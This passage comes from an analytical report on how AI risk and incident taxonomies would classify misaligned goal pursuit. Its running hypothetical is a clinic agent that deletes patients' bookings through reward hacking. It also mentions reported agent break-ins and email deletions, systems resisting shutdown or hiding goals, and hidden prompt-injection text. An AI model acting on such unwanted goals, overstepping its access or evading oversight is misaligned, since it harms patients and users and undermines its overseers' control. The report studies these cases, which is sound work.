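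Yampolskiy's "Independently" would not have neatly fit misaligned goal pursuit, though. The clinic's agent learned its goal from a score that the vendor chose badly and did not improve itself, so its case is closer to a mistake before deployment. Most unwanted goals learned in training can be traced to a human choice like this, so a coder using the old table would often have had to choose between "By mistake" and "Independently" with little evidence.

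### What can count as "AI, intentional"

Slattery and colleagues coded 1,390 of the 1,612 risks in the 2025 version. Of the rest, 135 had too little information and 87 did not fit the definition of a risk. The next table combines the three fields. Each cell gives the percentages of coded risks timed before deployment, after deployment and "Other", in that order.

| Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent "Other" |
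|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 / 18 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 2 | <2 / 3 / 2 |
| AI | <2 / 5 / 3 | 2 / 15 / 4 | <2 / 9 / 2 |
| Other | <2 / 2 / <2 | <2 / 2 / 2 | <2 / 4 / 7 |

The most common combination, at 18%, is a human intentionally causing harm after deployment, which covers most misuse. The second, at 15%, is an AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment, which covers most capability errors, such as the agent's misread date. The clinic's defective synchronisation script would probably count as "Human, unintentional", as a programmer's mistake. The grid therefore separates errors and bugs from deliberate harm fairly well, as long as the coder knows what happened.

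"AI, intentional" accounts for 5% of coded risks after deployment and 3% with timing unspecified. With the small share before deployment, that makes somewhere between 110 and 140 risks. At least three kinds of case can fall there:

- **Harmful design by people:** the vendor builds the agent to drop patients whose treatment loses the clinic money.
- **A user's scheme:** the clerk orders the deletions, and the agent carries them out.
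- **The system's own unwanted aim:** the agent deletes bookings because it has come to pursue a short list.

Some coders would enter "Human, intentional" for the vendor's design and the clerk's order, so coders are likely to split misuse between the two codes.

In the published figures, 75% of the risks in the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm are "Human, intentional" and 9% are "AI, intentional". For disinformation, surveillance and influence, the figures are 66% and 8%. Yet the descriptions of both subdomains begin with "using AI systems to", which implies a human user.

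The highest rate, 67%, is in the subdomain for AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities. Its description allows for harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failure. The own-goals subdomain is larger and, by rough arithmetic from the published shares, contains about 50 of the risks coded "AI, intentional", probably less than half of the total. Someone who filtered the repository by this code to find misaligned goal pursuit would have to read the entries and discard many.

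### How the shares have changed between versions

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions of the repository, which grew from about 770 risks in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported the shares in the first version.

| Version | Risks | Entity: AI | Entity: human | Before deployment | After deployment |
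|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | About 770 | 51% | 34% | 10% | 65% |
| April 2025 | 1,612 | 41% | 39% | 13% | 62% |
| December 2025 | 1,725 | 42% | 38% | 13% | 62% |

In the latest version, Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 risks, 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. They left out 136 risks for lack of information and 87 that did not fit their definition, but do not explain the absence of another 22.

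The share of risks attributed to AI fell by ten points in eight months because the team added 22 documents, not because AI systems became less dangerous. If the older codes stayed the same, only about a third of the risks in the new documents were attributed to AI. A document that lists many categories also affects these shares more than one that lists few, because each category counts as a risk. The results look different when counted by document. In the 2025 version, only 13% of risks were pre-deployment, but 39 of the 65 documents (60%) included at least one.

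The entity field is better suited to finding subjects that the literature has neglected, a use Slattery and colleagues suggest to researchers, than to targeting regulation. They also suggest that regulators could use it to choose interventions, with training requirements for the risks attributed to human decisions and technical standards for the 42% attributed to AI. But they point out that many "AI risks" require people to do something differently in design, development or governance. If a coder entered "AI" because a sentence began with "the model", the code doesn't show who should act.

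### What counts as deployment

Yampolskiy did not define deployment, so Slattery and colleagues took it to mean that a product is being used by end users "rather than just by developers". A risk that occurs while only developers are using the system is therefore pre-deployment.

The timing field in the MIT taxonomy records who was using the system, so it doesn't show whether the harm reached the public. This matters for agents that misbehave in tests. Only OpenAI was running the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the break-in is pre-deployment under the MIT definition, although it harmed an outside company. The agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails was working for a user, so that event is post-deployment, assuming the agent was a released product.

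Timing is harder to code when a developer runs a safety test on a model it released months ago. The model fits the short definition's phrase "trained and deployed", so the code would be post-deployment, but the test has no end users, which suggests pre-deployment. Timing is also harder to code when a developer's own staff use an unreleased model for their daily work. They are arguably end users, but they are also developers, so a coder would need a rule to decide between the two.

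An unwanted goal also tends to arise at one time and cause harm at another. The clinic's agent acquired its goal in training and deleted the bookings after deployment. The MIT examples of pre-deployment risks include vulnerabilities from programming errors, so a coder could reasonably classify the agent's problem as pre-deployment. Another would classify it as post-deployment because of the deletions, and a third would apply the rule for several values and enter "Other". The same uncertainty appears in the documents, where 49% of the own-goals risks have "Other" for timing, 31% are post-deployment and 19% are pre-deployment.

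Slattery and colleagues accept that the two phases are a simplification. In their 2025 paper they suggest that several stages might work better, and in their 2026 article they note that developers now deploy, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles. Adding a separate value for harm during testing would be a modest change and would help classify the events most relevant here.

### Applying the fields to events

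Slattery and colleagues wrote the causal taxonomy's definitions for passages in documents, but the AI Incident Database applies them to events almost word for word. Its page on the MIT taxonomy describes the classifications as the automatic output of work by Simon Mylius and calls that description provisional. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, about a tool that links the initiative's datasets, also presents entity, intent and timing as dimensions that apply to both risks and incidents.

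Using the same fields for risks and incidents lets readers compare what the literature warns about with what the press reports. For a passage in a document, a coder can decide what is "presented as the main cause" from the text alone. But several reporters may describe the same incident differently, so the coder has to decide whether to record what happened or what the reports claim. The definitions still refer to how a risk is "presented", which suggests recording the claims. For the Hugging Face break-in, that could give a different intent code for each article.

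The word "occurs" also means something different for risks and incidents. Coding a risk as "unintentional" describes how a writer imagines that harm might come about, while coding an incident that way makes a claim about real people and systems, which may be false and which a company could dispute. The MIT AI Risk Initiative seems aware of the difference, since it instructs AI assistants to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks.

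The automatic coder of the incident database does not seem to have followed the repository's coding rule for "Other". Coders used that value for between a fifth and a third of risks in the repository, depending on the field, but it accounts for only about 1% of incidents in each field. One reason may be that reports of real events are more specific than general warnings. But real incidents usually involve both a human decision and an AI system's output, so "Other" should have been common in the entity field if the automatic coder had strictly applied the rule for cases that fit several values. It more likely picked whichever cause seemed most prominent, which means that a count of "AI" incidents and a count of "AI" risks do not measure the same thing.

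Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users can apply the taxonomies reliably to new risks, and they recommend such a test. They do report agreement on 21 of 23 records, but only about which papers to include in the review. Incidents would be harder to code consistently than new risks, since two coders could disagree about what happened as well as about how to apply the definitions.

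## Choosing between the MIT categories for unwanted goals and for lack of capability

The three causal fields do not show whose goal an AI system pursued. The MIT domain taxonomy comes closer, because its subdomain 7.1 is titled "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Neither the OECD's documents nor the schemes native to the AI Incident Database have a category with a similar title. The title of 7.1 seems to fit the clinic's agent, which deleted patients to shorten a waiting list, but the text under it is much looser, and several neighbouring subdomains would also fit the agent.

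### What the description requires

Slattery and colleagues describe 7.1 in three parts:

- **Conduct:** AI systems act against ethical standards or against what people want or value, above all the people who design or use them.
- **Origin:** people may introduce this behaviour during design and development, for example through reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation.
- **Consequence:** the system may use dangerous capabilities, such as manipulation or deception, to seek power, copy itself or achieve other goals.

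Category 7.1 requires only the conduct described in the opening sentence of its definition. The origin and the consequence are optional because the definition introduces them with "may". The conduct doesn't include having a goal, so a coder who worked from the opening sentence alone would never have to ask whether the system was pursuing one.

The consequence is also worded differently in the paper and on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website. In the paper, misaligned behaviour may "result in" the use of dangerous capabilities, but on the website it may "result from" their use. The difference is probably a mistake, but it reverses cause and effect. A coder using the website's wording could choose 7.1 for any system that deceives someone, including one that a fraudster told to lie.

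### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Developers often train an AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score, called the reward, stands in for what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when the system finds a way to score well that defeats their purpose. The clinic's vendor rewarded a short waiting list, and deleting patients from the list shortens it more quickly than treating them.

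In goal misgeneralisation, the score rewards the right behaviour in training, but the system learns a different goal that happens to earn the same score there. If the vendor had trained the agent on a simulated calendar in which patients could leave the list only after treatment, an agent that aimed to get patients treated would have behaved the same in training as one that aimed for a short list. They would behave differently only at the real clinic, where the agent can delete bookings.

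To tell the two apart, a coder would ask whether the training score would have rewarded the deletions. Category 7.1 covers both, so the answer doesn't affect the code, but either finding would be strong evidence that the agent had an unwanted goal. That evidence would have to come from the vendor.

The longer account of 7.1 adds other causes, including reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that produces its score, and goal drift, in which its goals change over time. Goal drift could begin after release, which is another reason not to limit 7.1 to goals that originate in development.

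### Three readings and the evidence for each

The opening sentence, the title and the longer account support three different readings of 7.1.

| Reading | What the coder must find | Evidence needed | Rude chatbot | Clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (opening sentence) | Conduct that conflicts with ethical standards or people's goals | The output or action, and a standard to judge it by | Yes | Yes |
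| Goal-based (title) | Actions that steer toward an outcome nobody responsible wanted | Logs, the training set-up, or the same aim across different situations | No, unless the rudeness served an aim | Yes |
| Narrow (longer account) | A system that also escapes or resists human control | Concealment, resistance to shutdown, or gathering of resources | No | No |

On the broad reading, a transcript of a chatbot insulting a customer is enough to put the incident in 7.1, because the insults violate ordinary ethical standards and probably the designers' goals. On the goal-based reading, the coder would have to show that the insults served some outcome. For example, the rudeness could be a case of reward hacking if the operator had trained the chatbot to prolong conversations and angry customers typed for longer. Showing this would require the training score and the logs of many conversations.

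The narrow reading comes from the longer account's emphasis on AI that might rival or surpass human intelligence. Slattery and colleagues write there about systems that resist shutdown, hide their objectives until nobody is watching, or acquire money and power because these help with almost any goal, and the clinic's agent did none of these things.

The goal-based reading matches misaligned goal pursuit most closely. The broad reading does not separate unwanted goals from lack of capability, because an agent that misreads a date also acts against its users' goals. The narrow reading would leave out most of the cases that could serve as early warnings.

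The choice of reading also affects what experts' ratings of the category mean. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the 24 MIT subdomains in three rounds. Each expert rated the severity of harm only in areas they knew. For "AI misalignment", apparently their short label for 7.1, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was about 17% if organisations and governments added no new mitigations and 9% with pragmatic ones. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. An expert thinking of systems that resist shutdown would presumably give a higher figure than one thinking of the whole range the category covers. Saeri and colleagues attribute the sharp disagreement on misalignment to the lack of historical base rates, but acknowledge that their risk groupings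 may have hidden important distinctions.

### Why lack of capability is the easier code

Coders may enter only the single most relevant subdomain, but the rule does not define relevance. Slattery and colleagues' 2026 article describes the domain taxonomy as a classification by effects, which works for discrimination or environmental harm. However, subdomains 7.1 and 7.3 ("Lack of capability or robustness") describe how a system went wrong, and no subdomain is specifically for patients who miss treatment. The coder of the clinic case therefore has to choose by cause, although the taxonomy is meant to classify effects. Saeri and colleagues list the single-label constraint among their limitations because their risk areas overlap but the taxonomy "forced distinct labels".

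Subdomain 7.3 covers an AI system's failure to fulfil its intended purpose. Slattery and colleagues found four situations in the literature where this happens:

1. The system lacks a skill or has developed it poorly.
2. It meets conditions that its training did not anticipate.
3. It cannot handle unusual or hostile inputs.
4. Its design contains an oversight, an undetected bug or an error.

All four clinic cases can fit this list. Misreading the date counts as a missing skill, and the defective synchronisation script is a bug if the coder treats the script as part of the AI system. The vendor's badly chosen score is a design error, as a badly chosen score would be in most cases of reward hacking. Even the clerk's sabotage could count, because the examples of design oversights include a lack of safeguards against unintended uses.

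The overlap with 7.1 is sometimes explicit. Slattery and colleagues illustrate a lack of moral reasoning with a healthcare system that schedules patients' treatment in a technically effective but immoral way. A journalist who did not know about the log could describe the clinic's agent in almost the same words. Goal misgeneralisation also tends to appear when a system meets conditions its training did not cover, which is the second situation on the list.

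The two categories differ in how competent the system is. A system that lacks robustness does badly in unfamiliar conditions, while a system with a misgeneralised goal may do very well at the wrong thing. To choose between them, it helps to ask whether a more capable version would have done less harm. A more capable agent would have read the date correctly, but it might have deleted the patients faster and left fewer traces. It might also have understood what the vendor really wanted, but that would not help if training had rewarded it for acting against the vendor's wishes.

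Coders who have only news reports will tend to choose 7.3, because it requires just that a system did not do what people expected. Almost any incident report shows this. Choosing 7.1 on the goal-based reading also requires a reason to believe that the system was steering toward the result. This difference may partly explain why 7.3 is the most common subdomain in the AI Incident Database, with 253 of the 261 incidents in domain 7.

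### Other subdomains that compete with 7.1

Subdomain 7.2 (dangerous capabilities) covers what a system is able to do, such as deceive people, attack computers or copy itself, no matter who uses the ability. Slattery and colleagues point to 7.1 for systems that use such abilities for their own goals instead of at a person's direction. Subdomain 4.2, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, belongs to the domain for malicious actors.

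Saeri and colleagues put a harm in 4.2 if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and in 7.2 if misuse, misalignment and accident could each cause it. This rule suits warnings, which can leave open how the harm would happen. An incident happened in one particular way, so a coder who knows what happened should rarely need 7.2. That category is still useful for tests that only show what a model can do.

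A system that hacks a company on its own initiative would fit better under 7.1 than 4.2. The title of 4.2 could mislead a coder because it mentions cyberattacks, but the category is meant for cases where people use AI systems to cause harm. Autonomous weapons are harder to place. Slattery and colleagues recognise that these can fail in ways nobody intended, but mostly treat the risk as a result of decisions by the people in control, so a drone with an unwanted learned goal could end up in 4.2.

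Coders should also check which numbering a source uses. In the paper and the AI Incident Database, 4.2 means cyberattacks and 4.3 means fraud, but the two numbers are swapped on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website.

**Security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2).** Suppose a message to the clinic contains hidden text that instructs the agent to clear the calendar. This case fits 2.2, which explicitly covers inputs that people craft to make a system behave unsafely. The vendor, the clinic and its staff all oppose the result, as they would if the agent had an unwanted goal of its own, but here the goal is the attacker's.

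The category for multi-agent risks (7.6) covers harm that arises from the interaction of several AI agents. Slattery and colleagues divide these risks into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents that miscoordinate share a goal. In one example, driving models trained on American and Indian customs for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they all aimed to clear a path. Agents in conflict may each serve their own users faithfully. Collusion is closer to 7.1, because the agents cooperate in ways that people do not want. The coder can ask whether any one of the agents would have caused the harm alone.

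The AI Incident Database's copy of the taxonomy has only 23 subdomains and stops at 7.5, probably because it follows an earlier edition. A collusion incident in the database has to go into 7.1, 7.3 or another subdomain, so its counts are not strictly comparable with the repository's.

**Loss of human agency (5.2).** This subdomain covers people delegating important decisions to AI systems and systems making decisions that reduce human control. It would apply if the clinic's staff let the agent decide who needed treatment and stopped checking its decisions, even if the agent did exactly what they had asked. An agent that resisted being switched off would fit both 5.2 and 7.1, but 7.1 is the better choice because its longer description mentions resistance to shutdown.

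### A decision sequence for coders

A coder who adopts the goal-based reading could ask the following questions in order and stop at the first "yes".

1. **Did a person intend the harm?** If the person attacked or manipulated the AI system, enter 2.2. If the person used it as a tool, enter the closest subdomain in domain 4.
2. **Did the harm depend on several agents, none of which would have caused it alone?** Enter 7.6. With the AI Incident Database's copy, go on to the next question.
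3. **Is there evidence that the system steered toward an outcome that its developers, deployers and users did not want?** Enter 7.1. The harmful outcome is not sufficient evidence by itself.
4. **Does a subdomain in domains 1 to 3, 5 or 6 describe the harm?** Enter it, for example 1.2 (toxic content) for the rude chatbot.
5. **Is there evidence of a missing skill, poor robustness or a faulty design?** Enter 7.3.
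6. **Does the record show only that the system has a dangerous ability?** Enter 7.2.
7. **Is the answer to every question "no" or "unclear"?** Leave the field blank.

With the log, the coder assigns 7.1 to the clinic's agent at the third question. Without it, the coder would have no evidence of an unwanted goal or a missing skill and would leave the field blank. Entering 7.3 instead, as most coders would probably be tempted to do, would turn it into a category for unexplained failures. Slattery and colleagues also left this field blank for 203 of the 1,612 risks in the 2025 version.

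Under this sequence, an incident in which an agent shortened the list by dropping disabled patients would be coded 7.1 and missing from a search for discrimination unless it had a second code. The clerk's sabotage also fits domain 4 poorly. The closest subdomain covers fraud or manipulation for personal advantage, and the others cover influence campaigns and mass harm.

### How often the subdomain appears in the repository

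In the 2025 version of the repository, category 7.1 contains roughly 100 risks, or 7% of the total, and appears in 48% of documents. The table compares it with the alternative categories. The entity column gives the percentages for human, AI and "Other", and the intent column gives them for intentional, unintentional and "Other".

| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents | Entity | Intent |
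|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Own goals | 7% | 48% | 9 / 72 / 18 | 50 / 13 / 36 |
| 7.3 Lack of capability | 9% | 56% | 19 / 66 / 15 | 5 / 70 / 24 |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% | 7 / 91 / 2 | 69 / 15 / 17 |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% | 7 / 70 / 24 | 28 / 46 / 26 |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency | 3% | 33% | 29 / 26 / 45 | 16 / 39 / 45 |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities | 7% | 37% | 77 / 6 / 16 | 73 / 15 / 11 |
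| 4.2 Cyberattacks and weapons | 5% | 57% | 76 / 15 / 9 | 85 / 1 / 13 |

Among these subdomains, only 7.3 and 4.2 appear in more documents than 7.1, so unwanted goals are a standard topic in risk frameworks. The 3% for multi-agent risks comes from only three documents, one of which covers nothing else.

The intent codes distinguish 7.1 (unwanted goals) from 7.3 (lack of capability) quite well, with 50% of risks coded as intentional in 7.1 and 5% in 7.3. Writers who warn about a risk usually make clear whether the imagined system is pursuing a goal or failing at a task, so the coder can follow the text. Reporters who cover a real event often do not know which of the two happened.

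Even so, half of the risks in a subdomain about systems pursuing their own goals are not coded as intentional. Coders chose "Other" for the intent of 36% of the subdomain's risks, and chose it even more often for their timing. One likely reason is that some documents list reward hacking or a similar problem as a technical challenge without describing a system that acts on a goal. Coders may also have sometimes used the broad reading, under which a conflict with human values is enough. The published percentages don't separate these two effects, so the 7% is best taken as an upper limit on the share of risks that coders filed under 7.1 and that involve misaligned goal pursuit.

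## Coding intent, autonomy and technical cause in the AI Incident Database

Two groups have written schemes specifically for the AI Incident Database. CSET produced CSETv0 in 2021 and later replaced it with CSETv1, and Pittaras and McGregor produced GMF. None of these schemes has a category like MIT's 7.1, so a coder has to record the clinic's agent in the fields for intent, autonomy or technical cause.

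### Intent as the people responsible see it

CSET's annotators applied CSETv0 to 100 incidents. One field, "Probable level of intent", has three values, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines as follows.

| Value | Condition | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The harm arose because the system acted in an unexpected way | 72 |
| Deliberate or expected | The system acted more or less as expected by at least one person or entity responsible for it | 4 |
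| Unclear | The evidence is contradictory or too thin | 24 |

Annotators do not need certainty, since "highly likely" is enough for "Accident" or "Deliberate or expected".

Nobody at the vendor or the clinic expected the agent to delete patients, so the deletions are an accident by definition. An annotator who learned from the agent's log that it had aimed to delete them would still have to enter "Accident", because the field depends on what people expected.

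CSETv0 specifies whose point of view determines intent, which the MIT definition does not, so two annotators should agree more often. However, it gives the agent's deliberate deletions and a misread date the same value.

As in the MIT taxonomy, an outcome can be "expected" without being wanted. If an engineer at the vendor had predicted the deletions in a memo and the company had released the agent anyway, the code would change from "Accident" to "Deliberate or expected", even though the agent did the same thing.

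The clerk's sabotage is easier to code. Another CSETv0 field counts parties as responsible if they had operational control over the system or control over those who operated it. The clerk had that control and expected the deletions, so the code is "Deliberate or expected" even though the clinic's managers didn't know about the deletions.

### The failures that "Specification" takes in

CSETv0 has a separate field for causative factors within the AI system:

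- Specification (45 incidents): the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer, its operator or someone in a similar position.
- Robustness (35 incidents): the system operated unsafely because of its environment, a change in that environment, or the inputs it received.
- Assurance (16 incidents): people could not adequately monitor or control the system during operation.
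- Unknown or unclear (22 incidents).

The counts add up to 118, so some of the 100 incidents have more than one factor.

"Specification" is the value in CSET's schemes closest to misalignment, because a system that pursues a goal its designers did not want behaves contrary to their true intentions. But the definition doesn't require the system to pursue a goal, and almost every harmful error is contrary to somebody's intentions.

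| Clinic case | Intent in CSETv0 | Causative factor in CSETv0 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goal pursuit | Accident | Specification |
| Misuse | Deliberate or expected | Perhaps Assurance, since nothing stopped the clerk |
| Capability error | Accident | Specification, or Robustness if the date format counts as a difficult input |
| Product bug | Accident | Specification, if the script counts as part of the AI system |

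On a literal reading, an unwanted goal, a misread date and a broken script can all receive "Accident" and "Specification".

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET analysis, describes many real incidents from the database, and several also fit the definition of "Specification" well, whichever category CSET's annotators chose for them. LinkedIn's search algorithm apparently favoured men's profiles over women's. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allocated hours of home care to people with disabilities mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and the state's calculations were wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Faulty facial recognition led to at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest. In each case the system did something its designers presumably did not intend, and nothing suggests that it had an aim of its own.

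The word "true" makes coding harder because annotators have to guess what people really wanted. For example, Starbucks used an algorithm that scheduled shifts according to predicted store traffic. It saved the company money, but employees received constantly changing shifts at short notice. An annotator who thinks the company's intention was to save money would see no mismatch. Another might argue that Starbucks also wanted a schedule its staff could live with, and enter "Specification".

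The 45 incidents are therefore a very loose upper limit on misaligned goal pursuit among the cases whose technical cause annotators thought they could identify. The real number could well be zero. It is also unclear how consistently annotators applied the value. A notice on the database's CSETv0 page states that two annotators classify every incident independently, but it describes the scheme as CSET's second edition, which is CSETv1, so it may not apply to the older codes.

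### What CSETv1 counts as intentional harm

CSETv1 has no field for causative factors. Annotators had been unable to identify a causative factor in 22 of 100 incidents, and CSET had shifted its focus to harm. Hoffmann and Frase preferred to build on tangible harm because different people identify it more consistently.

The intent field also changed. On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, the field's question is "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" The definition distinguishes three situations.

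| Situation | Clinic example |
|---|---|
| Nobody designed the system to do harm | The vendor builds an ordinary booking agent, and the agent deletes patients |
| Somebody designed it to do harm, and the expected harm occurred | The vendor builds the agent to drop patients who lose the clinic money, and it does |
| Somebody designed it to do harm, but a different harm occurred | The same agent also drops profitable patients, whom the vendor meant to keep |

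An annotator can therefore record that a system departed from its designers' plan only if the plan was harmful. A booking agent that acquires an unwanted goal falls under "not designed to do harm", along with the Arkansas algorithm, the misread date and the broken script.

This question is narrower than the one in CSETv0 and probably easier, because an annotator can usually tell from news reports whether a product was a weapon, a fraud tool or office software. But the answer uses less information about the event itself. The vendor's memo would have changed the code in CSETv0 but not in CSETv1, because a vendor can predict a harm without designing the system to cause it.

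The clerk's sabotage is harder to code than before because an annotator could reasonably answer either yes or no. The question includes systems that people "deployed" to perform the harm, which could describe the clerk's use of the agent. But the explanation beneath it mentions only what the system "was designed" to do, and the vendor designed the agent for bookings.

CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* makes a similar distinction between intentional and unintentional harm. Intentional harm comes from a system that people design to harm others. Unintentional harm includes harm that occurs in ways the developers did not envision. The paper says this happens because data, users or conditions usually differ from those under which the developers created the system, or because the system has unintended biases. By this account, the harm from the clinic's agent is unintentional, but the explanation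 doesn't fit. The agent deleted patients because its training had rewarded short lists, and it could have done so even if conditions at the clinic matched those in training.

CSETv1's free-text fields can record some of the relevant evidence. An annotator could enter "reinforcement learning", the kind of training in which a system learns from a score, under "AI tools and methods", which would at least prompt a reader to ask about the score. But according to the instructions, annotators will probably lack this information and should enter "unclear" if they do. An annotator could also describe the agent's aim in full in the notes fields, with the same drawback as the free text in the OECD's framework.

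### Why autonomy does not show an aim

Both versions of CSET's scheme have a field for autonomy, and the levels correspond closely.

| Arrangement | CSETv0 | CSETv1 |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts, and nobody oversees it at the time | High (31 incidents) | Autonomy1 |
| The system decides or acts, and a person oversees it | Medium (36 incidents) | Autonomy2 |
| The system advises, and a person decides and acts | Low (14 incidents) | Autonomy3 |

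(CSETv0's annotators could not determine the level for ten incidents. In CSETv1, a low number means high autonomy, which is easy to get wrong.)

A high autonomy code in CSETv0 doesn't by itself show that a system was misaligned. Like the OECD's autonomy levels, the code depends on how people were involved rather than on what the system was pursuing. CSET's annotators gave "High" to 31 incidents, even though CSET wrote CSETv0 before companies sold agents built on large language models. Recommendation engines and autonomous driving were among the most common applications in the collection. A search engine can rank pages without supervision and without any goal beyond the ranking.

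A system with low autonomy can also have an unwanted aim. Suppose the clinic's agent can only suggest changes, and a receptionist must approve each one. The agent has learned to seek a short list, so it suggests marking the forty bookings as duplicates, and the receptionist approves. The code is Autonomy3, the lowest level, because a person made every decision. Filtering for Autonomy1 would exclude this incident, although the agent's aim is the same as in the original case.

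The levels do not reliably show how much oversight there was, either. Hoffmann describes a voice-recognition system that the testing organisation ETS used to detect people who sat English tests on behalf of immigrants to the United Kingdom. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, so formally the system only advised. Over three years it flagged 97% of recordings. The reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. An annotator who followed the formal procedure would enter Autonomy3, even though the reviewers never fully rejected the system's judgements.

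CSETv1's wording for Autonomy2 differs slightly between two pages. On the Annotator-1 page, Autonomy2 requires that a person "can observe and override" the system's decisions. On the AI Incident Database's page of charts for the same scheme, the person "actively observes the behavior". A driver who falls asleep while a driver-assistance system steers meets the first condition, at least in principle, but not the second, so two careful annotators could give the same crash different levels.

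Autonomy is still worth recording because it helps answer questions about supervision, such as whether a person had any chance to intervene. An unsupervised agent with an unwanted goal can also do more damage before somebody notices.

### Where a system's own aim fits among the six mechanisms

Hoffmann's 2025 analysis builds on incidents CSET had annotated with CSETv1. She looked for repeated patterns in the chain of events between an AI system's deployment and the harm, and identified six "mechanisms". She then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents, because CSET had not selected the earlier ones at random.

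| Mechanism | Side | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Intentional | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that create sexual images of people without their consent |
| AI misuse | Intentional | The user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | 4chan users imitating celebrities' voices to spread hate |
| Attacks on AI systems | Intentional | A cyberattack causes the system's behaviour or inaction | Prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safeguards |
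| AI failures | Unintentional | The system errs, malfunctions, degrades or produces biased output | The Arkansas care algorithm |
| Failures of human oversight | Unintentional | A team of people and machines fails | The cancelled visas |
| Integration harm | Unintentional | A working system has side effects in its setting | The Starbucks schedules |

This is the most careful treatment of intent in CSET's work because it distinguishes whose intent is involved. The developer and user generally both intend the harm in harm by design, only the user intends it in misuse, and the attacker intends it in an attack. This distinction is useful in practice because developers, users and attackers call for different interventions.

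Even if the vendor published a full account of the clinic case, including the agent's log, none of the intentional mechanisms would fit, because all of them require a person who wants the harm. A failure of human oversight would fit only if someone was supposed to check the deletions.

Integration harm is a more plausible candidate. The Starbucks algorithm optimised what the company had asked for at other people's expense, which resembles an agent shortening a list at the patients' expense. However, Hoffmann reserves this mechanism for systems that function as intended. The Starbucks algorithm did so by producing the savings the company wanted, whereas the clinic wanted to treat patients sooner and its agent removed patients from the list instead.

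The remaining mechanism is AI failures. Hoffmann describes the behaviour in this group as generally unexpected by developer, deployer and user, which fits the agent's behaviour. The problems she lists (errors, malfunctions, worse performance, bias) don't describe competent conduct well, but most coders would probably choose this mechanism anyway. It was by far the most common in the random sample, with 89 of the 200 incidents, so a few agents with unwanted goals would be hard to notice among them.

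The choice affects the remedy. For AI failures, Hoffmann recommends better evaluation of accuracy and reliability, and complaint procedures in which a person reviews the system's decision. Human review would help the forty patients, but an accuracy test might not detect the problem, since the agent was good at shortening lists. Hoffmann also points out that mitigation is easier when investigators can identify a motivated actor as the source of harm. An agent with an unwanted goal is arguably such an actor, and developers could examine and change its training, but her table groups it with mechanisms that have no such actor.

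Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum. Some developers are negligent and others recklessly disregard harm they could easily foresee, but outsiders rarely see enough of a company's decisions to tell the two apart. In doubtful cases she assumes that the harm was unintentional, and she suggests that later work could divide intent more finely. Her spectrum covers only human intent, so dividing it more finely would still not record the AI system's aim.

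Hoffmann argues that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with the capabilities of models, because many harmful incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. That is a good reason not to ignore such systems, but she did not measure capability, and her scheme has no mechanism category for capable systems that pursue the wrong goal. Such cases would be counted as AI failures, together with errors by much weaker systems, so the count would not show whether they had become more common.

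Some of this follows from the method, because mechanisms drawn from past incidents can only describe what the press had already reported. Hoffmann's analysis appeared in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Her random sample of 200 incidents did find much more intentional harm than CSETv0's annotators had. In 48 incidents, she could not tell whether someone had misused a model or built one for harm, but either way the harm was intentional. CSETv0's annotators classed four of 100 incidents as deliberate or expected. The comparison is rough because the older collection was not a random sample and predates cheap image and voice generators.

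### How GMF annotators label goals, methods and failures

GMF annotators use three sets of labels to describe the AI system in an incident. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* illustrates them with incident 72, the mistranslated greeting.

| Label set | What it records | Labels for incident 72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI System Goals | The task for which people deployed the system | Translation |
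| AI Methods and Technologies | How its developers built it | Neural Network, Distributional Learning |
| AI Failure Causes | Technical reasons for the harm | Distributional Bias, Limited Training Data |

Annotators mark a label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. They attach one or more snippets, which are passages from the news reports that support the label, and can add a comment explaining their reasoning. Readers can therefore check the evidence for a label, which they can't do with CSET's intent codes or the MIT codes.

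The labels for incident 72 came about in these steps:

1. In the reports, Facebook rendered the Arabic greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, so the goal label is "Translation".
2. The annotator looks up other incidents with the same goal. These include incident 59, in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and incident 216, in which a popular Chinese app translated "Black foreigner" as a racial slur.
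3. One report mentions that Facebook had recently moved to neural machine translation. With what experts know about such systems, this leads to "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning" (methods that learn what words mean from the contexts in which they occur).
4. A report also notes that Arabic has many dialects and that translation services often get them wrong. Experts know that systems do worse in languages with little training text, and the similar incidents involved bias. The annotator enters "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias".

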